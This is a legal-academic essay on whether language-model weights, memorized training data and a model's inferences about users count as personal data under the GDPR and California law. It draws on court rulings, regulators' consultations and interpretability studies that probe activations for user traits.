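In September 2025, the Court of Justice again considered when a person is identifiable, in *EDPS v SRB* (C-413/23 P). The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that handles failing banks, took charge of the Spanish bank Banco Popular in 2017 and later invited its former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. The agency replaced the commenters' names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte. The agency had a list matching the codes to names, but Deloitte had no access to it. Several people complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive their comments.

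The Court held that a comment relates to the person who wrote it because it expresses that person's opinion. It also held that pseudonymized data are not automatically personal data for everyone. If Deloitte had no reasonable means of identifying the commenters, the comments might not be personal data for Deloitte. The agency still had to tell the commenters who would receive their data, because it could identify them when it collected the comments. The case arose under the data protection rules for EU institutions, which use the same definition of personal data as the GDPR.

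The ruling undermines part of Hamburg's argument. Anna's post describes her own illness and asks how others cope, so it relates to her just as the shareholders' comments related to them. If a model can reproduce the post, it is hard to see why that relationship would disappear inside the weights. But the ruling also supports the view that the same weights could contain personal data for one company and not for another, which the EDPB's opinion leaves little room for.

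The Swiss lawyer David Rosenthal had proposed something similar in 2024. On his view, whether a model contains personal data depends on who is using it and what that person is reasonably likely to type. Suppose a firm downloads a model and uses it only to sort invoices. None of its prompts will concern patients on a forum, so for this firm the model would contain no data about Anna. But the same file might contain data about her for a neighbor who wonders why she is so often off work.

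This has the advantage of tying legal duties to actual risks, but the comparison with Deloitte works only for some memorized data. Deloitte needed a separate list to connect the comments to names. If a model has memorized Anna's name along with her diagnosis, anyone who types her name gets the diagnosis without such a list. If she posted under a nickname instead, the model might reproduce the post for everyone, but only people who know her nickname or recognize her from the details could tell that it is about her.

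Publishing the weights makes it much harder for a developer to benefit from the ruling. The Court said that data can become personal when their holder passes them to others who have reasonable means of identifying the people concerned. The data are then personal both for the transfer and when the recipients use them. A developer that offers its weights to everyone cannot know who will download them, and one of its millions of users may well know Anna. The developer would therefore need to show that nobody is reasonably likely to extract her data, which is close to what the EDPB requires. The invoice firm has a better argument if it keeps the model to itself.

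A proposed EU amendment would write a version of the Court's approach into the GDPR's definition of personal data. A later section describes the negotiations.

### California, Britain and the German consultation

In California, Assembly Bill 1008, in force since January 2025, amended the state's main privacy law to specify that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including compressed and encrypted files and "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information". This rules out Hamburg's argument in California, since a system that can output personal information can qualify regardless of how it stores that information.

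The bill refers to AI systems, which normally include filters as well as weights. If a filter reliably blocks Anna's diagnosis, a company could argue that the system is not capable of outputting it, even though the weights are. California's law also excludes publicly available information, including what a business reasonably believes a person has lawfully made available to the general public. The GDPR has no such general exclusion. Much of what a model memorizes from the open web may therefore fall under the GDPR but not under California's law.

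Britain's Information Commissioner's Office has long accepted that AI models can contain personal data. Its 2020 guidance covered older methods for which this is easy to see, such as programs that classify a new case by comparing it with past cases stored in the model. In December 2024 the regulator responded to developers who said that their generative models store no personal data. It said that such models may embed training data in a retrievable form, that this could matter particularly for openly available models, and that the risk needed more research. This position is closer to the EDPB's than to Hamburg's, but it provides no test for telling which models contain personal data.

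Germany's federal data protection commissioner (BfDI) consulted the public in July and August 2025. The BfDI's *Consultation on the data protection-compliant handling of personal data in AI models* defines memorization broadly, so that it includes paraphrasing a training text. Every prompt starts a calculation that involves the model's parameters, some of which may encode personal data. The BfDI asked whether this calculation processes those data even if the answer contains nothing personal. If it does, the EDPB's position could have far-reaching consequences. For example, a company whose model encodes a person's health data could be processing those data each time anyone asks its chatbot for a recipe.

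Whether each calculation counts as processing might matter less than it seems to the company that holds the weights, because storing personal data is already processing. It could matter more to a business that pays for access to a model without holding its weights. If each calculation does count, that business may share responsibility for data it cannot inspect.

Two of the commissioner's staff, Bortnikov and Gosten, presented the results in January 2026 in *Personenbezug in großen Sprachmodellen*. The commissioner evaluated 30 submissions. One sixth held that language models are always anonymous, one sixth that they never are, and two thirds wanted a decision based on risk and context. Bortnikov and Gosten note that the "always anonymous" position contradicts the EDPB's opinion. More than half of the submissions came from business, so the results show what interested parties would like,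 not what most experts believe. The industry association Bitkom, for instance, stressed in *Datenschutzkonformer Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten in KI-Modellen* (2025) that models are not databases and that training is meant to capture patterns.

The largest group, 37%, called the risk of extraction real or high, and 27% called it low. Some of those who saw little risk argued that extraction yields only the data of public figures, who have different expectations of privacy. Even if they are right, information about a public figure is still personal data, so the argument does not exempt the model from data protection law. It might help a developer that relies on legitimate interest to justify keeping the data.

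The consultation did not officially settle the question, and the commissioner had said in advance that it would not prejudge the issue. However, the Datenschutzkonferenz, the joint body of Germany's federal and state data protection regulators, has moved away from Hamburg's position. In a resolution on adapting the GDPR to AI, it asked for new legal bases written specifically for AI and named the operation of models with memorized data as one area they could cover. Operating such a model would not need a legal basis if it never involved processing personal data.

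### What copyright courts have decided

Courts have examined what models contain more often in copyright cases than in data protection cases. A copyright ruling cannot decide whether weights are personal data, because the legal test is whether something contains a copy of a protected work, not whether it contains information relating to a person. But it can show how judges respond to the claim that a model contains only numbers.

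GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI over lyrics by nine well-known German authors. GEMA argued that OpenAI's models had memorized the lyrics and that the chatbot reproduced large parts of them word for word in response to simple requests, according to *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), a summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing. In November 2025 the Munich court largely agreed. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) explains that the court held memorization in the model to be itself an act of reproduction, separate from the reproduction when a user receives the lyrics.

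The law firm CMS reports that the Munich court considered it irrelevant that the lyrics existed only as probability values spread across many parameters. It was enough that the model could produce them in recognizable form. Hamburg rejected very similar reasoning. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* reports that the court also looked at the probabilities of the tokens in the memorized lyrics, which were often close to 100%.

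The case included a personal rights claim over altered lyrics that the chatbot had attributed to the wrong people. The court dismissed the claim, which did not concern whether weights contain personal data.

Wyczik, in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, objects that the court treated incidental memorization as copying and stretched the meaning of "reproduction" too far. This copyright objection would carry less weight under the GDPR, because the EDPB says that a model can contain personal data even if nobody designed it to produce them.

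The same Munich chamber went further in July 2026, in GEMA's case against the music generator Suno. PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case* reports that the court ordered the company to stop storing six musical works as parameters or other data structures inside its model. An equivalent order for personal data would require a developer to change the weights, however well its filters worked. Either decision could still be overturned. Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) noted in August that the OpenAI judgment was under appeal, and GEMA's own lawyers at RAUE (2026) said on the day of the Suno judgment that it was not yet final.

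The High Court in London reached a different result a week before the first Munich ruling. The photo agency Getty Images had sued Stability AI, arguing that its image-generating model, Stable Diffusion, was an "infringing copy" under British law. The judge accepted that an intangible thing such as a model could be one, but held that Stable Diffusion was not. Simkins' *Secondary ruling in Getty's UK showdown with Stability AI* (2025) explains that training on Getty's pictures had altered the weights, but that the weights contained only learned patterns and features and had never stored the visual information in those pictures.

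The London and Munich decisions can be reconciled. The Munich court was convinced that users could get the lyrics out of the model, while the London judge found that the model did not store the works at all. Neither court treated training on a work as sufficient proof that the model contains it. Together, the decisions fit a case-by-case approach like the EDPB's better than a general rule that models contain all of their training data or none of it.

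Getty has appealed, arguing that an "infringing copy" need not contain an actual copy. Tobitt (2025) reports that the judge gave permission to appeal because the point had "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models". The Court of Appeal took up the case in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. A victory for Getty would not transfer easily to data protection, because its argument depends on how the British statute defines an infringing copy, whereas personal data must contain information about someone.

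### Anna and a prime minister

The positions are easiest to compare using concrete cases. Suppose thousands of articles mention the office and party of Erik Holm, a fictional prime minister, and any large model can name both. Anna's post might have appeared only once, so that nobody can recover it from the model. Or other patients might have quoted it dozens of times, so that prompting the model with her name and a few of the post's opening words produces the rest.

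| Position | Holm's office and party | Anna's post, not recoverable | Anna's post, recoverable from her name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamburg | No personal data in the weights | No personal data in the weights | No personal data in the weights |
| EDPB | Personal data | None of Anna's data | Personal data |
| Depends on who prompts | Personal data for almost any user | None of Anna's data | Personal data for those likely to ask about Anna |
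| California | Probably excluded as publicly available | None of Anna's data | Personal information, unless her post counts as publicly available |

Holm's case suggests that almost no general-purpose language model is anonymous under the EDPB's test. The test makes no exception for famous people, and a user can learn who the prime minister is by asking the model an ordinary question, without any attack. The EDPB says that regulators must decide case by case, but a large chatbot seems almost certain to fail. A small model trained for a narrow task on carefully filtered data has a much better chance of passing.

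Anna does not gain rights over a model just because it is not anonymous. The EDPB describes whole models as anonymous or not, while the rights to access, correction and erasure belong to individuals and cover only their own data. A model that contains Holm's party and nothing about Anna is not anonymous, but it contains none of her data for the developer to erase.

Holm's party membership also reveals his political opinions, so it is special category data. The developer needs an exception to keep it in the weights and has an obvious one, because Holm manifestly made his membership public by campaigning under the party's name. The developer would also have a strong case for legitimate interest, since people reasonably expect to be able to look up who governs them. The law applies to Holm's data in the weights but very probably allows the developer to keep it there.

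If Anna's post is recoverable, the law applies in her case too, but the developer is in a much weaker position. It is uncertain whether she manifestly made her diagnosis public, and she could hardly have expected a chatbot to repeat it years later to anyone who typed her name. If no exception covers the post, the GDPR forbids the developer from keeping it in the weights, even if a filter stops the chatbot from showing it.

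Anna will usually not know whether her post can be recovered from the model. Under Hamburg's view, whether it can be recovered would not matter until the chatbot produced output about her. Under the EDPB's view, she could complain to a regulator without first extracting the post, and the regulator could ask the developer for its evidence that nobody else can extract it.

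## Whether inferences are personal data, and whether the ability to infer is

Even if nobody can recover Anna's post from a model, the model may infer that she has Crohn's disease when she asks about flare-ups and refrigerated injections. The EDPB's test for anonymous models does not cover such inferences. Most of the rules on whether the GDPR applies to them come from four Court of Justice cases, none of which involved language models.

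### Four cases on inferred information

In January 2009, YS, an asylum seeker, applied for a Dutch residence permit. The immigration service refused the application, and YS asked for the "minute", an internal note in which the case officer lists the applicant's details and explains how the law applies to them. The service had released these notes on request until July 2009. It stopped partly because applicants often misread the legal analysis and partly because officers had begun to write down less of their discussions. YS received a summary of the personal data in the note and went to court to get the note itself.

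In *YS v Minister voor Immigratie, Integratie en Asiel* (2014), the Court held that details such as the applicant's name, nationality and religion were personal data, but that the legal analysis in itself was not. At most, the analysis was information about how the authority had assessed the applicant's situation and applied the law to it. The Court reasoned that the right of access exists so that people can check that data about them are correct and have errors fixed, and that an applicant cannot check a legal analysis in that way. The European Commission had argued that an analysis based on someone's individual characteristics is information about that person.

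The Court's next decision makes it difficult for a chatbot company to use this ruling to argue that "this user probably has Crohn's disease" is merely its own assessment. Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, failed an exam and asked the accountants' institute for all the data it held on him, but the institute withheld his exam script. In its *Judgment in Case C-434/16 Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017), the Court held that personal data can include opinions and assessments, as long as their content, purpose or effect links them to a particular person. Both Nowak's answers and the examiner's comments on them met this condition.

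Nowak could not use the right to correction to fix his wrong answers, although he could have used it if the institute had mixed up two candidates' scripts. The Court also held that whether the comments were personal data could not depend on the rights Nowak would then have, such as the right to see them. This is hard to reconcile with the reasoning in *YS*, which the Court did not overrule. Perhaps the difference is whether the person could check the statement. Anna's medical records would show whether she has Crohn's disease, so a conclusion about her illness should be personal data under either decision.

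The third case came from Lithuania, where heads of publicly funded bodies had to declare their private interests, including the name of a spouse or partner. The Chief Ethics Commission published most of this information online. It found that OT, who ran such a body, had broken the law by not filing a declaration. The Court had to decide whether publishing a partner's name counts as processing special category data, since readers can often deduce someone's sexual orientation from it.

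The GDPR restricts data "revealing" political opinions or religion, but data "concerning" health or sex life, and "concerning" might suggest that the data must be more closely linked to the trait. In *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), the Court rejected that distinction, partly because the GDPR's own definition of health data uses the word "reveal". Data that can indirectly disclose a person's sexual orientation therefore have the stronger protection, even without proof that any reader has made the deduction.

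In the last case, a German pharmacist sued another who sold medicines on Amazon under the name Lindenapotheke, arguing that customers had not given explicit consent to the use of their health data. In its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-21/23* (2024), the Court held that the order details were health data, even though the medicines needed no prescription and a customer might well be buying for someone else. The details connect a person with a medicine and its uses, and a certain degree of probability that the medicine is for the customer is enough. This holds whether the information concerns the customer or another person.

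### Anna's conversation under these rules

Like a pharmacy order, Anna's questions to the chatbot connect her account with a treatment, and anyone who knows a little about the treatment can guess the illness. Under the *Lindenapotheke* ruling, her questions are therefore probably health data as soon as she sends them, before the model has computed anything. The possibility that she may be asking on behalf of her brother does not change this. The company needs both a legal basis and an exception to the prohibition on processing special category data. Explicit consent is the obvious exception, since the one for data she has made public does not cover a private chat.

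It is less clear whether the model's conclusion is a separate item of personal data while it exists only in the activations. The GDPR does not require that a human read the information, and in *Nowak* it was irrelevant whether the examiner could identify the candidate while marking. But a court could compare the activations to the case officer's reasoning in *YS* and treat them as part of the assessment. The answer has little effect on whether the company needs a justification, because calculating activations from Anna's message already uses her personal data. It could affect her right to a copy or a correction, but the activations will normally be gone long before the company's one-month deadline to respond.

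If a chatbot writes "has Crohn's disease" into a user's stored profile, the note is clearly personal data. It is about the user, she can check it, and the company has to be able to justify keeping it.

California ties its rule more closely to the stored profile. The state attorney general's *Opinion No. 20-303* (Bonta and Lee, 2022) concludes that a consumer's right to know what a business has collected about them extends to inferences the business generated itself. WilmerHale's *California Office of the Attorney General Clarifies What Constitutes an Inference* (2022) explains that this applies only if the business derived the inference from information that is itself personal under the statute and uses the inference to create a profile of the consumer.

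A stored note about Anna's illness would meet both conditions. An inference that shapes a single answer and then disappears might not meet the second, and an unused ability to infer certainly would not. According to Loeb & Loeb's *California AG Businesses Must Disclose Inferences Drawn From Consumers Personal Data* (2022), businesses do not have to disclose trade secrets involved in generating an inference. This limit on Anna's right is relevant to model internals, because she could learn what the company had concluded about her without learning how. The Attorney General's opinion carries weight with California's courts but does not bind them.

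### Reasonable inferences and the "law of everything"

Rights over an inference are of limited use if a company is still allowed to draw it. In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2018) argued that European law gave people too little control over inferences about them. Their examples include platforms that may be able to infer a user's sexual orientation, political opinions or risk of suicide, and lenders that used Facebook data to decide on loans.

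Wachter and Mittelstadt's "A Right to Reasonable Inferences" (2019) proposed a new right covering "high risk inferences", meaning those that damage someone's privacy or reputation, or that are hard to verify and still feed into important decisions. Before drawing such an inference, a company would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for it, why it is relevant to the decision, and whether the data and methods are reliable. The person could later challenge an unreasonable inference.

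The Court has since addressed one of their complaints, that sensitive inferences had too little protection, but it has not created a general duty to show that an inference is reasonable. Such a duty would suit credit scoring better than chat. A bank can justify one scoring method in advance, but a language model may make a different set of inferences from every sentence a user types, and its developer has no list of them.

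In *Information Privacy and the Inference Economy* (2022), the American law professor Alicia Solow-Niederman argued that a law built on people's control over their own data fails when companies learn patterns from some people and apply them to others. Anna has no control over the data of the thousands of other patients from whom the model learned to recognize her illness, even if she withholds her own. Daniel Solove, also an American law professor, argued in *Data Is What Data Does* (2024) that special categories are unworkable because almost any personal data can now support a sensitive inference. He would regulate what companies do with data according to the harm and risk involved.

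Nadezhda Purtova warned in *The Law of Everything* (2018) that the definition of personal data was coming to cover nearly all information. In one of her examples, a project on a nightlife street in Eindhoven collected sensor data to predict and influence how visitors behave. Even weather records could relate to those visitors, because the project used them for that purpose. She argued that if the definition is this broad, nobody can realistically comply with such demanding rules or enforce them.

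The objection has become stronger since the pharmacy ruling. An order for gluten-free food can suggest an illness, and an order for books can suggest a political opinion. Verfassungsblog (2025), a forum for constitutional lawyers, noted that it is already difficult to say which data can "reveal" a trait when AI can make anything relevant. What data can reveal also depends on the tools available. A shopping list that revealed nothing in 2016 might count as health data once a common model can infer an illness from it. So even if the law does not regulate a model's abilities, they may increase the amount of data that needs special protection.

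### Two attempts to narrow the rule

The European Commission briefly considered reversing the Court's approach. A draft of the Digital Omnibus, the Commission's package of amendments to the EU's digital laws, leaked in November 2025. The Austrian privacy group noyb published the relevant passages with its own comments in *Text of the internal draft amendments on the GDPR and ePrivacy* (2025). Under the draft, most categories of special category data would have covered only data that "directly reveals" a trait "in relation to a specific data subject". Genetic and biometric data would have kept their existing protection.

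The draft's preamble justified the change by claiming that, for most of these traits, there is no significant risk if someone can learn the trait only by comparison, cross-referencing or deduction. This would have undone the Lithuanian ruling, whose wording, as noyb pointed out, the draft copied but with the opposite meaning. The preamble made the same claim about cases in which the sensitive information does not concern a specific person with certainty, which would have undone the pharmacy ruling. Inferences would still have been personal data, so companies would have needed a legal basis for drawing them, but not an additional exception.

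Privacy groups objected that this removed protection where people most need it. *Why Digital Omnibus puts GDPR ePrivacy at risk* (2025), by the digital rights network EDRi, argued that modern discrimination works through inference. noyb described a woman who had never mentioned her pregnancy online. Advertising systems inferred it, and after she lost the pregnancy they kept showing her products for a child of the age hers would have been. noyb also pointed out that a patient who published a diagnosis would keep the special protection, while one who hid the diagnosis would lose it.

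The Ada Lovelace Institute (2025), a British research body, gave the example of a courier company that tracks its employees' phones and notices one of them visiting a clinic at lunchtime. It argued that the company could have kept the inferred illness on file and used it in promotion decisions. This is plausible for the location data but less certain for the note in the file, since "has a health condition" reveals the condition quite directly, however the company found out. The company might have replied that it was only guessing, and so lacked the certainty that the preamble required. Similarly, with a chatbot, Anna's questions would probably have lost their special protection, while a stored note naming her disease might have kept it.

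The Commission dropped the change before publishing the package on November 19 (Marrache, 2025, *EU Digital Omnibus Proposals To Reform Data And AI Laws*). The published version leaves the Court's broad reading in place and instead proposes a new exception for AI, which a later section examines.

The European Law Institute, an independent association of legal scholars and practitioners, has asked legislators to reconsider when the special rules for sensitive data apply. Its March 2026 response, *Making Simplification and Improvement Come True* (Wendehorst, 2026), would keep the rules for data "inherently and specifically linked" to a sensitive trait, such as health records, but not for a holiday photo of someone on crutches. The rules would also apply whenever someone processes data for a purpose related to such a trait, especially to record it, infer it or treat people differently because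 of it. Under the proposal, indiscriminate analysis of large datasets to train a general-purpose model would explicitly not count as processing for such a purpose.

This handles the clinic case much better than the leaked draft did, because an employer who uses location data to find out who is ill would remain under the special rules. It also avoids requiring every online grocer to get explicit consent. It is harder to apply to language models, because a purpose belongs to a company or a person, and a model may infer an illness that nobody asked it to look for. If the company behind Anna's chatbot used her questions to target advertising for medicines, its purpose would be clear, but if the chatbot inferred her illness while planning her trip, the company could say that its purpose was to help her travel.

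### From an inference to the ability to make it

So far, the law has applied to something that happens to Anna: a company receives her message, and its model draws a conclusion. A more ambitious argument would extend the law to the weights even before she writes anything:

1. What a model infers about an identifiable person is personal data.
2. The weights hold what the model needs in order to infer it.
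3. The law therefore governs that part of the weights.

The cases support the first step. The second is only partly true, because the weights contain general associations and Anna supplies the rest. A standard formula from probability theory separates the two:

odds after the questions = odds before the questions × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often people with the disease ask such questions than people without it. To take invented numbers, suppose that one person in 300 has Crohn's disease, which means odds of 1 to 299, and that the likelihood ratio for Anna's questions is 600. Then

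(1 ÷ 299) × 600 ≈ 2

The odds are now 2 to 1, or a probability of about 67%. A language model does not carry out this calculation explicitly, but its weights serve the same function as the two starting numbers, which are the same for everyone. If the model has no other information about Anna, its best estimate before she writes is one in 300, the same as for her neighbor. The 67% exists only once someone applies the general numbers to her message.

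The third step therefore requires treating a learned association as information about everyone to whom a model might apply it. The Court's reasoning weighs against this. In *Nowak*, the Court held that the exam questions were not the candidate's personal data, although the institute used them to assess him. In *YS*, even the Commission, which wanted a broad definition, accepted that a purely abstract interpretation of the law was not about the applicant. In the pharmacy case, the order was health data because it linked a customer to a medicine, while the leaflet listing the medicine's uses contains no information about any customer.

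An association can be so specific that it fits only one person. If a model has learned that the only veterinarian in a village has Crohn's disease, that is a fact about the veterinarian. The EDPB's test for memorized data already covers that fact if it came from the training data and someone can extract it. The objection to the third step holds for associations that many people share.

A defender of the argument could reply that information can also relate to people through its purpose or effect. Suppose an employer trains a model solely to spot chronically ill applicants from their cover letters. The associations it learns are meant for judging people, and they will affect whoever applies. But personal data must also relate to an identifiable person, and there may be no applicants yet when training ends. Once the first letter arrives, the GDPR applies to the letter and to what the model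 infers from it. If the associations counted as personal data before that, so would an insurer's mortality tables and most medical textbooks, and Purtova's objection would apply in full.

The law could still apply to the employer's plan. Training the model would require letters or health records from real people, and the employer would have to justify using them. Under the European Law Institute's proposal, the special rules would probably cover that use because its purpose is to build something that infers illness. This would be true even if the weights were not personal data.

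### A proposal that treats ability like possession

The Institute's response, by Wendehorst and seven others, comes closer to the third step in another proposal, a new Article 88d of the GDPR. It would make output personal data if someone can reasonably relate it to a real person, whether or not the developer trained on that person's data. The response gives the example of a system that writes that a journalist named Peter Smith was convicted of child abuse. If the system does this systematically, and the claim comes from the model rather than the user's prompt or a web search, whoever controls the model would have the same duties as if they stored the claim. The reason given is that controlling the model is "as good as controlling the personal data", because the right prompt can produce the data at any time.

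This would extend the law well beyond memorized data, to false claims that a model generates because they are statistically plausible. A real Peter Smith could demand action without showing that the claim was in the training set. The company might have to prevent the output before anyone had seen it.

The proposal fits Anna's conversation less well. Peter Smith's name and profession may be enough for the model to produce the claim about him, but unless the model has memorized that Anna is ill, it needs clues from her to infer it. The proposal excludes information from sources outside the developer's control, but it does not settle how to treat a conclusion that the model draws from a user's clues.

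The proposal is also weak evidence about current law. It describes that law as very uncertain and accepts that the data may not technically be "in the model". It would impose duties as if the data were there, which would be a new legal rule.

### Harm to groups and harm from combinations

A better reason to regulate associations is that they can harm people whose data played no part in creating them. Suppose a recruiter's system has learned that applicants who ask about toilets during business travel tend to take more sick leave, and it ranks them lower, even though some of them are healthy. noyb notes that such systems often work through correlations, without ever listing anyone as pregnant or gay. Wachter suggested in the abstract of a conference talk published by O'Reilly that a right to reasonable inferences could protect the privacy interests of groups as well as individuals.

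Data protection law applies when the system ranks an individual applicant, but the applicant's rights do little about the pattern. She probably does not know which group the system has put her in, and deleting her file would leave the pattern intact for the next person. Discrimination law may help if the pattern tracks disability or another protected trait. This gap is serious and is a reason for new rules about group harm, but it does not make a general pattern information about an identifiable person.

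KC and colleagues call a privacy harm compositional if every step is lawful on its own, every step is necessary for the harm, and the chain as a whole breaks the norms under which the person originally shared the information. A comparable chain without computers would be a person telling a friend a secret, the friend mentioning it at dinner, and a guest repeating it to the person's employer.

In their main example, X has survived cancer, and national law allows X not to tell insurers about it. X tells a chatbot with its memory feature on about the fear of a relapse, and later asks it to help with an insurance questionnaire. The answers it drafts leave out the cancer, but they mention that X still goes to a hospital for regular follow-ups and once took time off work for health reasons. X submits them, and the insurer's software rates X as a higher risk. The two companies never exchange data,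 and a review of either one could miss the problem, because the chatbot company would check whether its memory store is secure, and the insurer would check whether its software is accurate and fair with the answers it receives.

The example shows that inference can defeat a legal protection without anyone repeating the protected fact, but it is less clear that every step is lawful. The paper considers the objections that the chatbot reused X's notes for an incompatible purpose and that the insurance law might also cover indirect signs of a past diagnosis. Under the pharmacy ruling, regular hospital follow-ups are also very likely health data, so both companies would need an exception to use them. The paper is a legal argument built on a constructed case, so it does not show how often such chains occur.

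It also gives little support to the claim that the law governs the ability to infer. The harm does require the insurer's software to associate hospital visits with illness. But the proposed remedy is for the chatbot to record in its memory the setting in which X shared something and restrict use of that information in other settings. This would keep X's confidences out of the questionnaire while still allowing the chatbot to recognize what hospital follow-ups suggest when X asks it for medical advice.

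The GDPR can indirectly restrict the ability to infer in a similar way. If the company running Anna's chatbot has no valid basis for inferring her illness, it must stop. It might do so by deleting stored notes, instructing the model not to speculate about users' health, or retraining it. A regulator could order retraining if nothing milder worked, even though the model's associations were never personal data. The regulator would need evidence of what the model infers about its users and whether instructions or filters can prevent those inferences.

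## What a model infers about the person it is talking to

The simplest way to find out what a model can infer about someone is to give it their writing and ask. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) did this in *Beyond Memorization* with 520 public Reddit profiles. In one example, a commuter complains about always getting stuck at an intersection "waiting for a hook turn". GPT-4 placed the writer in Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual maneuver.

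The researchers first read the profiles and noted what they could infer about eight traits, including age, sex, income and location. They then had nine models do the same. The models' first guess matched the human label up to 85% of the time, and one of their top three guesses matched it up to 95% of the time, at about a hundredth of the cost of human readers. The researchers found almost no memorized text from the profiles, so the models must have worked from clues in the comments. Even after the comments were run through anonymization software, the models could still infer location and age from things like regional slang.

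The comments came from forums where people tend to reveal personal details, and an answer counted as correct if it matched what a human reader had concluded. The experiment therefore shows that a model can infer roughly what an attentive reader can when someone asks it to. Nobody asks Anna's chatbot to work out whether she is ill, so researchers have to examine a model's activations to find out whether it makes such inferences unprompted.

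### How a probe works

A linear probe is a small classifier that reads a trait from a model's activations. To build one for chronic illness, a researcher would collect a few thousand conversations, each labeled with whether the user is chronically ill. The researcher would run them through the model, leaving its weights unchanged, and record the activations at one layer after the last word. In a model with 8 billion parameters, this might give about 4,000 numbers per conversation. The probe multiplies each of them by a weight of its own and turns the sum into a probability:

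p = σ(v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + … + c), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The h's are the model's activations, the v's are the probe's weights, c is one more adjustable number, and σ converts any sum into a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the v's and c until the probabilities fit the labels. The researcher then tests the probe on conversations it was not trained on.

Suppose that there are only three activations, and that the probe has learned the weights 1, −2 and −0.5, with c at −0.5. Anna's questions about flare-ups and injections produce the activations 2, 0.5 and −1:

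(1 × 2) + (−2 × 0.5) + (−0.5 × −1) − 0.5 = 1

Since σ(1) ≈ 0.73, the probe gives a 73% probability that she is chronically ill. If another user's question about football produces the activations 0, 1 and 1, the sum is −3 and the probability is about 5%.

In 2024, researchers used probes of this kind on Llama-2-Chat, a chat model from Meta, to read users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They also built a dashboard that showed users these readings and let them change the traits by altering the model's activations. The probes were 94% to 98% accurate, but *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) showed that this figure is hard to interpret, because a simple classifier using only counts of short runs of words and letters in the conversation text was 92% to 98% accurate.

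The conversations were the reason. Two language models had written them, playing users with a given trait, so the trait was visible in the wording. When Garg trained the text classifier on one model's conversations and tested it on the other's, its accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%, which suggests that it had partly learned the writing style of the model. Garg proposes measuring how much a probe adds to what the text already gives away:

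share recovered = (probe − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the text classifier's accuracy, and the ceiling is the best possible accuracy. For gender, the floor was 0.92 and the probe reached 0.94. If the ceiling is 1, the probe covered about a quarter of the 0.08 gap between floor and ceiling, but that gap is too small to support a conclusion. Garg concludes that the 2024 accuracies neither establish nor rule out that the model represents its users' traits.

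*They Infer What You Meant* (2026) has a better test because its simulated users never say whether they want praise or criticism. Each user shares something and mentions either that it is a birthday present for their mother or that it is going in their portfolio. Probes on six models identified whether the context implied a wish for praise or for criticism 87% to 95% of the time, compared with 65% for a classifier that only counted words. The activations therefore contained information that a word count could not supply, although it was about the user's intention in one message and not a lasting trait like age or health.

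### Information that is present but unused

Even a perfect probe shows only that the activations contain the information. The model may ignore it. Take a tiny network whose last step is

output = 3a₁ + 0a₂

and suppose that a₂ is 1 for users with Crohn's disease and 0 for everyone else. A probe could read the illness from a₂ without a single mistake, yet the output would be the same for all users, because the network multiplies a₂ by zero. Real models show a milder version of this. *They Infer What You Meant* found that models represent what a user wants more reliably than they act on it.

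To find out whether a model uses the information, a researcher has to change that information and see whether the output changes. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used about 27,000 real chatbot conversations and 31,000 prompts written to get around safety rules. After each conversation or prompt, they asked the model multiple-choice questions about the user, covering 13 attributes such as gender, income, political orientation and emotional state. They call the resulting probabilities the model's "belief" about the user, which may be wrong.

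They then compressed the activations from each conversation into 128 numbers and inserted these into a second copy of the model that had not seen the conversation. They trained the compression so that the second copy would give the same answers as the first. They could then edit the inserted information, for example to change the user from male to female. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, such edits changed 78% of the answers about the chosen attribute, compared with 13% for random changes of the same size. Edits could also change a film recommendation or the protagonist of a story. But the edits also changed answers about the other attributes 37% of the time on average.

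Holmov and colleagues also found that probes trained on artificial messages work badly on real chats. Probes trained on messages in which users stated or strongly hinted at a trait scored at least 0.98 on similar messages, where 1 is perfect, but only about 0.4 on natural conversations. Probes trained on natural conversations scored around 0.7. Even that score measures agreement with the model's own answers, so it does not show that the model was right about anyone. When the researchers decoded the average user, the result for all three models was a middle-income European man, so a model's "belief" about a particular user may be little more than this default.

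### Real users and wrong guesses

Comparing a model's inferences with the truth requires users who have described themselves. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) used more than 34,000 conversations from about 2,700 paid participants who had reported traits such as age, gender, ethnicity and religion. They trained probes on two models, Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B. In the later layers, the probes usually beat both random guessing and always guessing the most common group, but not by enough to be reliable. The best scores were around 0.4 when the probe chose among all groups and 0.7 when it chose between two groups of equal size.

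The researchers also asked a larger model, Kimi K2.6, to state the traits directly. It did better than always guessing the most common group for only two of seven traits, gender and English proficiency. This does not contradict Staab and colleagues, whose profiles came from places where people talk about themselves, whereas most of the participants' conversations concerned set topics or everyday requests. The researchers also gave the model only one conversation at a time. Anna's questions are closer to the Reddit profiles because they contain strong clues. None of these experiments tested whether models infer a particular illness, so they provide no error rate for her case.

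Neplenbroek and colleagues then added questions about salary, benefits, medical care, law and politics to the end of each conversation. Where recommended salaries differed significantly between groups, the largest gap was at most $571. Recommendations in individual conversations could differ by as much as $20,000. The topic of the conversation predicted the advice best. People who had discussed luxury travel were told to ask for more, and people who had discussed looking for a job were told to ask for less. A model can therefore treat two users very differently without having inferred a trait of either.

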